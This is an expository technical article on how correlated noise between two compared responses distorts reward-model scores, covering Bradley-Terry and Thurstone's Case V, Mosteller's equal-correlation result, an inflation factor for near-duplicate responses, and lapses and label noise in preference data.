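# How correlated noise within compared responses distorts learned reward models

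## From pairwise judgments to a reward score

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number meant to express how good the response is. Developers train reward models on human judgments because people can recognise a helpful or clear answer more easily than they can write a rule for one. Usually a person, or a language model in their place, compares two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. A formula from the statistics of paired comparison then converts many of these choices into scores. The usual form of the formula assumes that every comparison is equally noisy. This assumption is doubtful when the two responses share most of their text, and when it fails, the scores can misstate how much better one response is than the other.

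### Training and using a reward model

Reward models are best known for their use in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the process in three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Then people compare responses, and developers fit a reward model to their choices. Finally, the language model, now called the policy, produces responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers can also use the scores without reinforcement learning, by sampling several responses to a prompt and keeping the one with the highest score.

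The reward model is itself usually a language model with a small extra layer, which turns the network's internal state at the end of the response into one number, r. Each training example consists of a prompt, the response that the judge chose and the response that the judge rejected. The network scores both, and the loss for the pair is

loss = −log logistic( r(chosen) − r(rejected) ), where logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

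The logistic function runs from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero, so the loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal. If the chosen response leads by 2.2 points, the loss drops to 0.11, and if it trails by 2.2 points, the loss rises to 2.3. Training changes the network's weights to lower the average loss over the dataset.

Suppose many judges compare the same two responses, A and B, and a fraction p of them prefer A. Setting the derivative of the average loss to zero gives logistic(r(A) − r(B)) = p. The score gap that minimizes the loss is therefore the log-odds of the preference, ln(p / (1 − p)). If 90 percent of judges prefer A, the gap is ln 9, or about 2.20.

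Real datasets rarely contain many judgments of one pair. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modelling with public leaderboards that rank chatbots by the same formula. One such leaderboard had 1.7 million comparisons among 130 chatbots, whereas a typical reward-modelling dataset has about half as many comparisons as responses, so each response appears only once. The network must therefore generalise from one pair to similar pairs. Sun and colleagues prove that, under smoothness conditions on the true reward, a network trained this way predicts preference probabilities more accurately as the number of comparisons grows. Their theorem assumes the formula that links scores to choices, which needs separate justification.

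### Utility plus noise

The usual justification goes back to 1927 and the psychologist Louis Thurstone. Observers who compare the same two weights, or the same two samples of handwriting, do not always give the same answer. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, explained this by supposing that the perceived value of each item fluctuates from one occasion to the next. Economists later built the same idea into what they call random utility models. Each response has a utility u, the average value that judges place on it. In any one judgment some noise ε shifts the perceived value up or down, and the judge picks the response with the larger sum. A wins when

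u(A) + ε(A) > u(B) + ε(B), which is the same as ε(B) − ε(A) < u(A) − u(B).

The preference rate is thus the probability that the difference between the two noise terms is less than the utility gap. The noise in A or B affects the choice only through this difference.

Noise can mean variation in one person's repeated judgments or variation between people, and the algebra is the same for both. Thurstone began with a single observer who makes the same comparison many times, then extended the law to a group in which each person judges once. He thought the extension was safe unless prejudices for or against particular features split the group. Sun and colleagues use the group interpretation for language-model data. They assume that each annotator has a fixed bias about each response and would always answer the same comparison the same way, so the only randomness is in which annotator is chosen.

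### Two formulas from two kinds of noise

Thurstone distinguished five cases of his law, and the simplest, Case V, remains the most popular. In Case V the noise is normal, its standard deviation σ is the same for every item, and the two noise terms in a judgment have zero correlation. The difference between two independent normal variables is again normal, with variance σ² + σ² = 2σ². It follows that

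P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (u(A) − u(B)) / (√2 σ) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. The denominator is the noise of the difference, d, which equals √2 σ under these assumptions. Thurstone took σ as his unit and turned the formula round: the gap between two items is 1.4142 times the normal deviate that corresponds to the observed proportion. A preference rate of 90 percent has a normal deviate of 1.28, so the gap is 1.81 σ, or 1.28 d.

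Reward models generally use the Bradley-Terry formula instead, which follows from a different noise distribution. The Gumbel distribution is a lopsided bell curve whose cumulative probability at g is exp(−exp(−g)). Its convenience lies in a change of variable that *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) uses to derive choice probabilities. If ε is a standard Gumbel variable, then exp(−ε) follows an exponential distribution with rate 1, the distribution of the waiting time for an event that is equally likely at every moment. The quantity exp(−(u(A) + ε(A))) is then a waiting time with rate a = exp(u(A)), and the corresponding quantity for B has rate b = exp(u(B)). A larger perceived value means a shorter wait. The judge's choice therefore has the same probabilities as a race between two independent waiting times, and the chance that A's ends first is the integral of a·exp(−at)·exp(−bt) over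 all t, which is a / (a + b). Written out,

P(A preferred to B) = exp(u(A)) / ( exp(u(A)) + exp(u(B)) ) = logistic( u(A) − u(B) ).

With reward scores in place of utilities, the negative logarithm of this probability is exactly the training loss given above.

The formula is older than this derivation and does not depend on it. According to Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, Ernst Zermelo published it in 1928 for rating chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Some of the derivations in that paper do not involve noise. One starts from the requirement that the odds of A over C equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. The January 2026 survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* lists the alignment of AI systems with human preferences among the model's applications.

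Interpreting the formula in terms of noise requires an assumption that Sun and colleagues state explicitly: the difference between the two noise terms follows the same standard logistic distribution for every prompt and every pair of responses. Independent Gumbel noise with one common scale guarantees this. Both formulas follow mathematically from their assumptions about noise. Whether human judgments satisfy those assumptions is an empirical question, and the demanding requirement is that the same distribution hold for every pair.

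The choice between normal and Gumbel noise makes little practical difference. For the pair on which 90 percent of judges agree, Bradley-Terry gives a gap of 2.20 in its own unit. Dividing by the standard deviation of the standard logistic distribution, π/√3 or about 1.81, converts this to 1.21 standard deviations of the difference. Case V gives 1.28, about 6 percent more. Hamilton and colleagues also report that the two fitted models are usually very similar. The models differ more for near-certain preferences because the logistic curve has fatter tails, as *How to Analyze Paired Comparison Data* (Tsukida and Gupta, 2011) points out. At 99 percent agreement the gaps are 2.53 for Bradley-Terry and 2.33 for Case V, and at 99.9 percent they are 3.81 and 3.09. Conclusions derived from normal noise therefore carry over well to Bradley-Terry rewards for moderate preferences, and less accurately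 for lopsided ones.

### The zero, the unit and the gaps

Both formulas depend only on differences between utilities, so a reward of 3 has no meaning by itself. Adding 5 to every score doesn't change the predicted choices. If all comparisons are between responses to the same prompt, adding a different constant for each prompt doesn't change them either.

The unit of utility is arbitrary too. Doubling both the utilities and the noise leaves every choice unchanged, so the scale of the noise is not identifiable from choices alone. Analysts therefore set it to 1. In *Note on the scale parameter*, a teaching note on choice models, Bierlaire warns that the unidentified scale still exists and matters when someone applies the model. Bierlaire also shows that every option becomes equally likely to be chosen as the noise grows without limit. As the noise shrinks to zero, the better option always wins,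 however small its advantage.

An interval scale has an arbitrary zero and unit, but the differences between its scores can be compared. Tsukida and Gupta give the example of Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures: a rise of 20 degrees is twice a rise of 10 on either thermometer, though 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. An ordinal scale gives only the order of the items, not the distances between them, so any rescoring that preserves the order is as good as the original.

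Whether the distances between scores matter, or only their order, depends on how the scores are used. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to get the order right, since its purpose is to identify good responses. This is correct for selection, because the highest-scoring of sixteen samples stays the highest under any order-preserving change. Reinforcement learning, however, maximises an average, which depends on the distances. Suppose three responses have scores of 0, 1 and 3. A policy that always gives the middle response earns 1, and a policy that gives the worst and the best equally often earns an average of 1.5. If the middle score rises to 2, the order stays the same, but the first policy becomes the better one. The distances also influence how far training pushes a policy, so they bear on reward overoptimization, the fall in true quality that begins when a policy is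 pushed far enough to raise a learned reward.

The sizes of the utility gaps are estimated entirely from preference rates, which measure each gap relative to the noise. If the noise is normal, the gap equals the normal deviate of the preference rate multiplied by d, the standard deviation of the difference in noise between the two responses. The analyst can estimate the deviate from the data but has to assume d. If the assumed d is twice the true value, the estimated gap will also be twice the true gap. More judgments of the same pair will make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

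Thurstone described this difficulty in another 1927 paper, *Equally Often Noticed Differences*. His example has three specimens, A, B and C, whose perceived excellence varies by different amounts. The noise in B is 1.5 times that in A, and the noise in C is 1.5 times that in B. B lies above A by one standard deviation of A's noise, and C lies above B by one standard deviation of B's. Judges then prefer B to A 71 percent of the time and C to B 71 percent of the time, even though the second gap is 1.5 times the first. Case V assumes a single standard deviation for all items, so it would record the two gaps as equal.

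Standard reward modelling makes the same simplification. Sun (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gives a fuller loss that divides the score gap by a term for how difficult each of the two responses is to evaluate, and recovers the usual loss by setting all those difficulties to 1. Sun compares the usual loss to a single rating system for chess, Go and poker, since some prompts are much harder to judge than others. Even the fuller loss adds the variances of the two noise terms, which is right for independent noise but ignores any correlation between them.

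Suppose a prompt asks why the sea has tides, and one sentence of a twenty-sentence response wrongly states that the Sun has a stronger effect than the Moon. An editor corrects only that sentence. Of 100 judges who see both versions, 95 prefer the corrected one. Another 100 judges compare two explanations of the tides by different writers, with no sentence in common, and 95 of them prefer the same one. The Bradley-Terry formula assigns both pairs a reward gap of ln 19, or about 2.94. But the one correction may or may not be worth as much as all the differences between the two writers' explanations. That depends on how noisy each comparison was, which the 95 percent rates don't measure.

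## Thurstone's correlation term and the case of equal correlations

How noisy a comparison is depends on the noise in each response and also on whether the two noise terms rise and fall together. Thurstone at first left the second point out. Thurstone, in *Psychophysical Analysis*, an article that preceded the law of comparative judgment in 1927, took the standard deviation of the difference between two perceived values to be the square root of σ1² + σ2², on the assumption that the two deviations are uncorrelated. The law itself has a further term:

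u(1) − u(2) = z · d, where d² = σ1² + σ2² − 2ρσ1σ2.

Here z is the normal deviate of the rate at which judges prefer response 1, and σ1 and σ2 are the standard deviations of the noise in the two responses. The within-pair correlation, ρ, is the correlation between the two noise terms in the same judgment.

The extra term comes from squaring the difference between the noise terms and averaging over judgments. The two squares average to σ1² and σ2², and the cross term averages to −2ρσ1σ2. If σ1 is 3 and σ2 is 4, then d is 5 when ρ is zero, 3.6 when ρ is 0.5 and 1 when ρ is 1. A shift that raises both perceived values cancels in the comparison, so judges agree more often. If ρ is −1, every upward shift in one response comes with a downward shift in the other, and d rises to 7.

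### The five cases

Each of Thurstone's five cases is a version of this law with its own assumptions.

| Case | Who judges | Correlation ρ | Standard deviations | Noise of the difference d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | One observer, many times | Same for all pairs | Any | √(σ1² + σ2² − 2ρσ1σ2) |
| II | A group, once per pair each | Same for all pairs | Any | √(σ1² + σ2² − 2ρσ1σ2) |
| III | Either | Zero | Any | √(σ1² + σ2²) |
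| IV | Either | Zero | Nearly equal | About 0.707 (σ1 + σ2) |
| V | Either | Zero | Equal | √2 σ |

Even in Case I, Thurstone assumed that the correlation ρ was practically constant within a series of items, because if every pair had its own ρ, the unknowns would outnumber the observed preference rates.

Case IV replaces the square root with a sum, which makes the equations linear and easy to solve by hand. The approximation is good. For standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, it gives a d of 1.77, and the exact value is 1.80. Thurstone expected Case IV to be the most useful in future work. He thought Case V suitable for "rather coarse scaling" and warned that nobody should assume equal standard deviations without an experimental test. He also noted that the psychologist Edward Thorndike was already using Case V in effect, in scales for the quality of handwriting and children's drawings, without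 setting out the theory behind it.

Case V is still in use. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (October 2026) fits it to a language model's own preferences, using 12,500 comparisons between items from a bank of 500 concepts. The paper fixes σ at 1 and assumes that utilities are independent across items.

### Thurstone's reasons for a zero correlation

Thurstone knew that the correlation might not be zero, and he described two opposing influences on it. The first is the judge's mood. A judge in a more generous mood than usual will see a little more excellence in both handwriting specimens, so the noise terms rise together and ρ is positive. The second is contrast. If one specimen looks unusually fine, the one beside it may look worse than it otherwise would, which makes ρ negative.

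Thurstone argued that contrast is strongest when the items differ in only one respect, as lifted weights and shades of gray do, and weakest when they have many other perceptible attributes. Handwriting specimens and children's drawings are complex, so he judged it safe to set ρ to zero for them. Contrast should also be slight between items of nearly equal value, the ones judges confuse often enough for the method to work. He presented the link between complexity and contrast as a conjecture that needed experimental confirmation.

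The argument addresses only negative correlation. If complexity weakens contrast, it removes a reason to expect a negative correlation, but a generous mood would still raise the perceived value of two complex specimens as easily as that of two simple ones. Thurstone gave no measurement of ρ for either kind of material. His examples were also separate specimens, so he did not consider two items that are mostly identical, such as a text before and after one correction.

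When each judge compares a pair only once, the correlation instead describes how utilities vary together across judges. Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt (2005), in *Structural Equation Modeling of Paired-Comparison and Ranking Data*, describe Case III as the assumption that utilities are uncorrelated in the population of judges. For two explanations of the tides, this would mean that judges who value one explanation more than average have no tendency to value the other more than average too. This is implausible if both explanations rely on equations and some judges like equations. They therefore treat Case III and Case V as special cases of a model in which all the utilities may be correlated.

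### The inflation factor

Suppose that the two responses have equally variable noise, with standard deviation σ. The law then reduces to

d = σ √(2(1 − ρ)).

An analyst who uses Case V assumes that d is √2 σ whatever the true correlation. The analyst multiplies the normal deviate z by √2 σ, although the true gap is z times σ √(2(1 − ρ)). Dividing the first product by the second gives the inflation factor, the number of times too large that Case V makes the gap:

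inflation factor = 1 / √(1 − ρ).

The table applies this to two responses whose utilities differ by half a standard deviation of the noise.

| Correlation ρ | d, in units of σ | Judges who prefer the better response | Gap according to Case V, in units of σ | Inflation factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.73 | 61% | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| 0 | 1.41 | 64% | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 69% | 0.71 | 1.41 |
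| 0.75 | 0.71 | 76% | 1.00 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 87% | 1.58 | 3.16 |
| 0.96 | 0.28 | 96% | 2.50 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 99.98% | 5.00 | 10 |

The factor grows slowly at first. At a correlation of 0.5, Case V exaggerates the gap by about 40 percent, which an analyst might tolerate in a rough scale. The factor grows much faster near 1, doubling between 0.96 and 0.99. A negative correlation makes Case V understate the gap, so contrast between responses would partly offset the effect of a shared mood.

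All of these figures follow from the model with normal noise and equal variances. If the variances differ, the inflation is smaller, because noise of unequal size cannot cancel completely. For example, with standard deviations of 3 and 4 and a correlation of 0.96, d is 1.4, whereas independent noise would give a d of 5. The inflation factor is therefore about 3.6, compared with 5 for equal variances at the same correlation. Pair-specific error, which is noise from the act of comparing, also keeps d above zero however similar the responses are.

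The Bradley-Terry formula gives somewhat larger factors for lopsided preferences because the logistic curve has fatter tails than the normal curve. The log-odds of the preference are 3.22 in the row for a correlation of 0.96 and 0.57 in the row for zero correlation. A reward model fitted to these rates would therefore make the reward gap about 5.7 times as large in the first case as in the second, although the utility gap is the same in both.

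### Equal correlations change only the unit

An inflation factor of 2 does no harm if it applies to every pair. In the first of three papers with the main title *Remarks on the method of paired comparisons*, the statistician Frederick Mosteller (1951) proved that analysts can assume equal correlations instead of zero correlations and keep the Case V method unchanged.

If every item has the same standard deviation σ and every pair has the same correlation ρ, the variance of the difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ) for every pair. The unit of utility is arbitrary, so the analyst may choose the unit that makes this variance 1. The gap between any two items is then the normal deviate of the preference rate, and ρ drops out of the equations. Thurstone's unit, σ, differs from Mosteller's by a constant multiplier.

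If three responses have utilities of 0, 1 and 3, in units of σ, and every pair has a correlation of 0.75, Case V places them at 0, 2 and 6. The second gap is still twice the first, and dividing all the scores by 2 restores the original values. With real data, the preference rates contain sampling error, so the estimated gaps do not add up exactly. The customary remedy is to average each item's normal deviates against all the other items, a calculation that also doesn't use ρ. Mosteller showed that these averages are the least-squares solution, meaning they minimize the sum of squared differences between the fitted and observed gaps.

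Mosteller considered this a large relaxation of the model. He could easily imagine a set of attitude questions with correlations of .34, .38 and .42, but found it hard to imagine that all the correlations were zero. The inflation factors for his three values are 1.23, 1.27 and 1.31. The largest exceeds the smallest by less than 7 percent, so roughly equal correlations distort the relative sizes of the gaps very little. Earlier users of Case V had declared the correlations to be zero, but Mosteller pointed out that this declaration made no difference to the model. He credited Louis Guttman, who had published on paired comparisons in 1946, with noticing the same thing independently.

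The theorem weakens the simplest objection to Case V, that real correlations are surely not zero. In the 2026 study of 500 concepts, for example, independence is a stronger assumption than the fit requires, because equal correlations would leave the concepts' relative positions unchanged. They would still affect statistics such as the study's measure of decisiveness, which averages how far the predicted choice probabilities lie from one half. Raising a common correlation makes choices more lopsided and so raises this measure, even if the utilities and the noise in each item stay the same.

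The correlation must also be the same across everything the analyst wants to compare. If it is 0.5 among all the responses to one prompt and 0.75 among those to another, the scores within each prompt will be correctly spaced. But the unit will differ between the prompts, so a gap of 1 on the first will represent more utility than a gap of 1 on the second.

### Correlations that differ between pairs

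Mosteller's proof depends on d being the same for every pair. When correlations differ, Case V stretches some gaps more than others, and no change of unit can undo this. For example, 95 of 100 judges agreed in each of the two comparisons of tide explanations. The normal deviate for 95 percent is 1.645, so Case V makes both gaps 2.33 σ. Suppose the noise is uncorrelated between explanations by different writers but has a correlation of 0.96 between the original and corrected versions of one explanation. Then the gap between the different writers' explanations is 2.33 σ, but the gap between the two versions is only 0.47 σ, one fifth as large.

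Unequal correlations can also make Case V rank utility gaps in the wrong order. A gap of 2 σ with uncorrelated noise produces a preference rate of 92 percent. A gap of 0.5 σ with a correlation of 0.96 produces 96 percent, so Case V assigns the larger score difference to the smaller improvement. Within a single pair, Case V still scores the better response higher. That response wins more than half the time whenever d is above zero, so its normal deviate is positive, and multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change its sign.

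Psychometricians of the 1950s developed methods for some departures from a constant d. Gulliksen (1951), in *A Least Squares Solution for Successive Intervals and Paired Comparisons*, allowed the standard deviations to differ between items but kept all the correlations equal. Gulliksen (1958), in *Comparatal dispersion, a measure of accuracy of judgment*, named the noise of the difference comparatal dispersion and proposed it as a measure of how ambiguous a set of comparisons is. He estimated ratios of these dispersions together with the scale values and applied the method to food preferences. Such methods can recover only so much, because choices between two options are not enough to determine the correlations, as Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*.

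In his second paper, Mosteller examined a different violation of the Case V assumptions, in which one item's standard deviation differs from the others. If the analyst applies Case V anyway, the other items keep their proper spacing and only that item is misplaced.

The averaging explains why. Suppose that four ordinary responses have utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, in units of the usual d, and that a fifth has a utility of 3.5 but varies so much that every comparison with it is twice as noisy. Each ordinary response's average then includes one normal deviate that is half its proper size, which shrinks all the gaps between the ordinary responses by the same 10 percent. A change of unit corrects this. The fifth response's own deviates are all halved, which pulls its average towards the middle of the scale. Once the ordinary responses are back at 0, 1, 2 and 3, the fifth sits at 2.61. Case V therefore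 ranks it below the response at 3, even though 60 percent of judges prefer the fifth response in a direct comparison.

The error is contained in this way only if judges compare every item with every other. Most responses in a reward-modelling dataset appear in only one pair, so no set of ordinary comparisons constrains their estimated scores. The theorem also concerns an item that is unusual in all of its comparisons, whereas two near-identical responses may have ordinary noise in every comparison except the one between them.

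### Dependence between separate judgments

Within-pair correlation is between the two noise terms in one judgment. Separate judgments can also depend on each other because they share a judge or an item, and much of the later literature on "dependent" paired comparisons is about this. Cattelan (2012) reviews that literature in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*. In the review's main example, 303 students in Vienna compared six European universities two at a time, choosing where they would rather spend a semester abroad. A student who is unusually fond of Paris will tend to choose the Paris university in all five of its comparisons, so these choices are not five independent pieces of evidence. Contests between animals have no judge, but their results are still dependent when the same animal takes part in several.

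Correlation within a pair and correlation between judgments can each occur without the other. Suppose that one judge compares A with B and then A with C, and that the noise terms of the three responses are independent and equally variable. The within-pair correlation is zero in both comparisons. But if the judge's taste for A persists, both differences include the same noise term for A, so their correlation is 0.5. If instead every judge makes a single judgment, each in a mood that raises or lowers the judge's valuation of both responses together, the within-pair correlation is high but the judgments are independent of one another.

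Correlation between a judge's repeated answers makes the estimated preference rate less precise but doesn't change its expected value. If 20 judges each answer the same comparison five times and never change their minds, the 100 recorded choices contain only as much information as 20. For a preference rate near one half, the standard error is 11 percentage points, instead of the 5 that an analyst would calculate for 100 independent choices. Recruiting more judges will bring the estimate closer to the expected rate. Within-pair correlation changes the expected rate itself, so the inflation remains however many judges take part.

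Dependence between judgments also distorts tests of whether Case V fits. Mosteller presented such a test in his third paper. The analyst fits the scores, calculates the preference rates they imply and compares these with the observed rates using a chi-square statistic. With k items, the test has (k − 1)(k − 2)/2 degrees of freedom. It essentially checks whether the gap from A to C equals the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C. Mosteller tried it on the American League's 1948 baseball season, treating the eight teams as items and their games as comparisons, and found good agreement. Other baseball data tended to fit too well, perhaps because each rate mixed home and away games.

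The test has limited power to detect a faulty assumption. Mosteller calculated its power for three items of nearly equal value, with 48 judgments of each pair. If one true preference rate is 12.5 percentage points away from the rate that consistency requires, for example 62.5 percent instead of 50, the chance of rejecting Case V rises only from 5 to 16 percent. The test will probably miss an item with an aberrant standard deviation if the item lies near the middle of the scale. It cannot detect a correlation common to all pairs, because Case V reproduces the resulting preference rates perfectly. With only two items there are no degrees of freedom, because some score gap will match any preference rate. The same is true of a response pair in a reward-modelling dataset if neither response appears in another pair, except that the network tends to give similar texts similar scores, which connects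 the pair to the others.

Mosteller's calculation treats the sampling errors in the preference rates as independent. Bock (1958), in *Remarks on the Test of Significance for the Method of Paired Comparisons*, showed that they are correlated when people differ in their preferences and the same people judge several pairs. If a sample includes too many admirers of A, the rate at which A beats B will be too high, and so will the rate at which A beats C. Both errors are consistent with a higher score for A, so the fitted score absorbs them and the chi-square statistic comes out smaller than it would with independent errors. Analysts who use the test will therefore accept Case V too readily. Bock derived bounds on the effect that make a valid test possible in some cases and provide usable standard errors for the scores. When the same people made all the comparisons, a good fit is weaker evidence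 for Case V than Mosteller's test would suggest, which qualifies his remark that the model seemed to fit data rather well in practice.

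## Which noise cancels when two responses overlap

Equal correlations do no harm because they change only the unit of the scale. Overlap makes the correlations unequal, since two versions of one explanation share more noise than two explanations by different writers. A simple model gives the size of the effect.

Suppose that each response consists of a shared part, which appears in both, and a part of its own. The shared part has the value s and the noise ε(S). The parts that differ have the values a and b and the noise ε(a) and ε(b). If values and noise simply add up, a judge perceives response A as s + a + ε(S) + ε(a) and response B as s + b + ε(S) + ε(b). Subtracting the second from the first leaves

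perceived difference = (a − b) + ε(a) − ε(b).

The value and the noise of the shared text both cancel in the comparison. Losing the shared value is harmless, because the utility gap is a − b however good the shared text is. But an analyst who assumes independent noise will mistakenly count the shared text's noise twice, once for each response, when it adds no noise to the comparison.

Let τ² be the variance of the shared noise and δ² the variance of the noise in each differing part, with all three noise terms independent. Each response then has a noise variance of σ² = τ² + δ², the noise of the difference is d = √2 δ, and the within-pair correlation is

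ρ = τ² / (τ² + δ²).

ρ is the fraction of a response's noise variance that comes from the shared part. If all twenty sentences of the tides explanation contribute equal and independent noise, correcting one of them leaves a correlation of 19/20, or 0.95, between the noise in the two versions. Case V makes the gap √20 times too large, or about 4.5 times. When m of n such sentences differ, the factor is √(n/m).

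Overlap is only a rough guide to ρ. If the sentence about the Sun and the Moon is the hardest to judge and contributes half of the noise variance, ρ is 0.5 and the inflation factor is only 1.4. In a medical answer, one changed dose might account for most of the noise. Identical text can also differ in value between the two responses. An error in the second line of a proof may make every later line worthless, and those later lines then belong with the part that differs.

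### Moods, doubts and tastes

Thurstone expected a positive correlation because of generous moods. A mood that raises every response by the same amount cancels in every comparison, whether or not the responses overlap, so it produces the equal correlations that Mosteller showed to be harmless. Suppose mood alone gives unrelated responses a correlation of 0.5, and near-identical responses have a correlation of 0.96. The inflation factors are then 1.41 and 5, so Case V exaggerates the gap between near-identical responses 3.5 times as much as the gap between unrelated ones.

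Noise from uncertainty about the text, by contrast, makes ρ rise with overlap. A judge who wrongly believes that a paragraph contains an error will mark down every response that includes the paragraph. The mistake cancels only when both responses include it. *Diverging Preferences* (2024), an analysis of why annotators disagree, lists errors as one cause, because some are hard to detect and people differ over how serious they are.

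Differences in taste cancel in the same way when both responses share the feature that judges disagree about. Much of the disagreement in *Diverging Preferences* concerns length, layout and whether a refusal was appropriate. A judge who wants one short paragraph will equally dislike two versions of a long answer with numbered points, so that dislike doesn't affect the choice. But if an editor turns the paragraphs of an answer into numbered points, the full disagreement about layout can affect the comparison, even if nearly every word stays the same. Estimating ρ from shared words would give a high value in this case, although much of the noise doesn't cancel.

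### Noise from the act of comparing

Contrast effects don't cancel, because they shift the two responses in opposite directions. If B's presence makes A look better by c and A's presence makes B look worse by c, the perceived difference changes by 2c. Contrast that only stretches the difference leaves the choice unchanged, but contrast that varies from judgment to judgment adds noise. Thurstone expected contrast to be strongest when items differ in only one respect, as two responses do when they differ by one edited sentence. For such pairs, contrast could partly offset the cancellation of other noise.

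Contrast is one example of noise that arises when a judge puts two responses side by side. Others are a slip of attention or a change of mind about which quality matters most. According to Cattelan, Yoshio Takane added a separate error term for each pair to Thurstone's model in 1989, and Ulf Böckenholt and Rung-Ching Tsai later gave this pair-specific error the same variance, ω², for every pair. With equally variable responses, the noise of the difference becomes

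d² = 2σ²(1 − ρ) + ω².

The first term shrinks to zero as ρ approaches 1, but ω² remains. To find the inflation factor, compare this d with its value at zero correlation, which also includes ω². The ratio is

inflation factor = √( (2σ² + ω²) / (2σ²(1 − ρ) + ω²) ),

and it can never exceed √(1 + 2σ²/ω²). With σ = 1 and ω = 0.5, d falls from 1.5 for unrelated responses to 0.5 for nearly identical ones, so Case V inflates the gap by a factor of 3 at most.

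| Correlation ρ | Inflation with ω = 0 | Inflation with ω = 0.5 | Inflation with ω = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 1.34 | 1.22 |
| 0.9 | 3.16 | 2.24 | 1.58 |
| 0.96 | 5 | 2.61 | 1.67 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 2.89 | 1.71 |
| Approaching 1 | No limit | 3 | 1.73 |

The size of ω therefore matters a great deal for near-duplicates, and repeated judgments give some idea of it. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two language models repeatedly judge the same pairs of responses on 29 tasks. Both changed their verdicts about 14 percent of the time on average. Their verdicts never changed on many questions and were nearly random on others, so a single ω for all pairs is probably too simple. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68 percent of the time. If every choice had a fixed probability and the sessions were independent,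 a person would have to favour one side 80 percent of the time to be this consistent. People repeated their preference 74 percent of the time when they had first called one response much better, and 59 percent when they had called it slightly better.

Neither experiment isolates ω. Someone who misjudges the differing part one day and judges it correctly on another will also reverse a choice, and that noise belongs to the response. The experiments also miss the opposite case, in which a stable quirk leads a judge to prefer A to B every time, although the judge's general tastes would predict the reverse.

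### Lapses

Judges may guess because they overlook an edit, are tired or have no opinion. These guesses don't cancel, and unlike the noise considered so far, they persist however large the utility gap is. If a fraction g of judges guess and the rest prefer the better response at a rate of p, the observed rate is (1 − g)p + g/2, which cannot rise above 1 − g/2.

Random clicking can occur at the same rate for all pairs, but oversights should become more common as overlap grows, because there are fewer differences to notice. Oversights can then reverse the distortion. If an edit changes a response's utility by 0.5 σ, the noise in the two versions has a correlation of 0.96, and there is no pair-specific error, judges who notice the edit prefer the better version 96 percent of the time.

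| Judges who miss the edit and guess | Observed preference for the better response | Gap according to Case V, in units of σ |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96% | 2.50 |
| 10% | 92% | 1.94 |
| 25% | 85% | 1.44 |
| 50% | 73% | 0.87 |
| 70% | 64% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 55% | 0.16 |

At 70 percent, the two errors happen to cancel and Case V gives the correct gap. Above that, it underestimates the gap. These figures follow from the model, and nobody seems to have measured how often annotators overlook edits of different sizes in language-model responses.

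*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read two responses before choosing. Re-reading was more common among annotators who agreed with each other, while going back and forth between the responses at least twice was more common among those who disagreed. Going back and forth looks like indecision, but the study didn't vary how much the responses overlapped. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some annotations express no opinion. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6 percent of prompts. They also found that the inconsistencies leaned in particular directions, so treating them as purely random is a simplification.

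Researchers who train reward models on noisy labels have started to let the error rate vary between pairs. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each label has its own probability f of being the reverse of the judge's real preference, which changes a preference rate of p to an observed rate of (1 − f)p + f(1 − p). If a fraction g of judges guess, f = g/2. The paper's model predicts f from the responses' lengths, their reward scores, and how predictable their wording is to a language model. Its inputs include the differences in length and score between the two responses, but no measure of how much text they share.

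*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) links labelling errors to similarity. The study compared pairs of trajectories from simulated robots. Each trajectory is a record of a robot's states and actions. A program labelled the pairs correctly from the true rewards, and the researchers then reversed 10 to 40 percent of the labels. In one condition, the smaller the distance between two trajectories, the more likely their label was to be reversed.

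Li and colleagues say this noise is generally easier to learn from than uniform noise, which affects all pairs alike, because similar trajectories earn similar rewards and an error about them does little harm. Their final scores support this claim only weakly. Robots trained with similarity noise beat those trained with uniform noise in four of the twelve combinations of task and error rate, three of those on the same task, and results varied widely between runs. The noise rule is also an assumption about people, and Li and colleagues leave tests with human judges to future work. As written, the rule can make a reversal more likely than not for very similar pairs, whereas a person who sees no difference would presumably guess.

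Their test with a vision-language model as the judge is more informative. On a pole-balancing task, a small model mislabelled 46 percent of pairs, mostly pairs of similar images. A robot trained on its labels still scored −201, far better than the −2,237 of one trained on labels with the same rate of uniform errors. But similar images of a pole also show similar angles, so the utility gaps were small too, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of similarity from the effect of small gaps.

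Judges don't have to guess if they can decline to choose. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses robot data in which pairs of segments too similar to compare have a special label, and skips those pairs in training. It then looks for less similar pairs to show people. *DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues, 2025), which uses walking robots, trains a second model on which pairs people called indistinguishable, and uses that model's predictions to favour pairs that people should find easier to tell apart.

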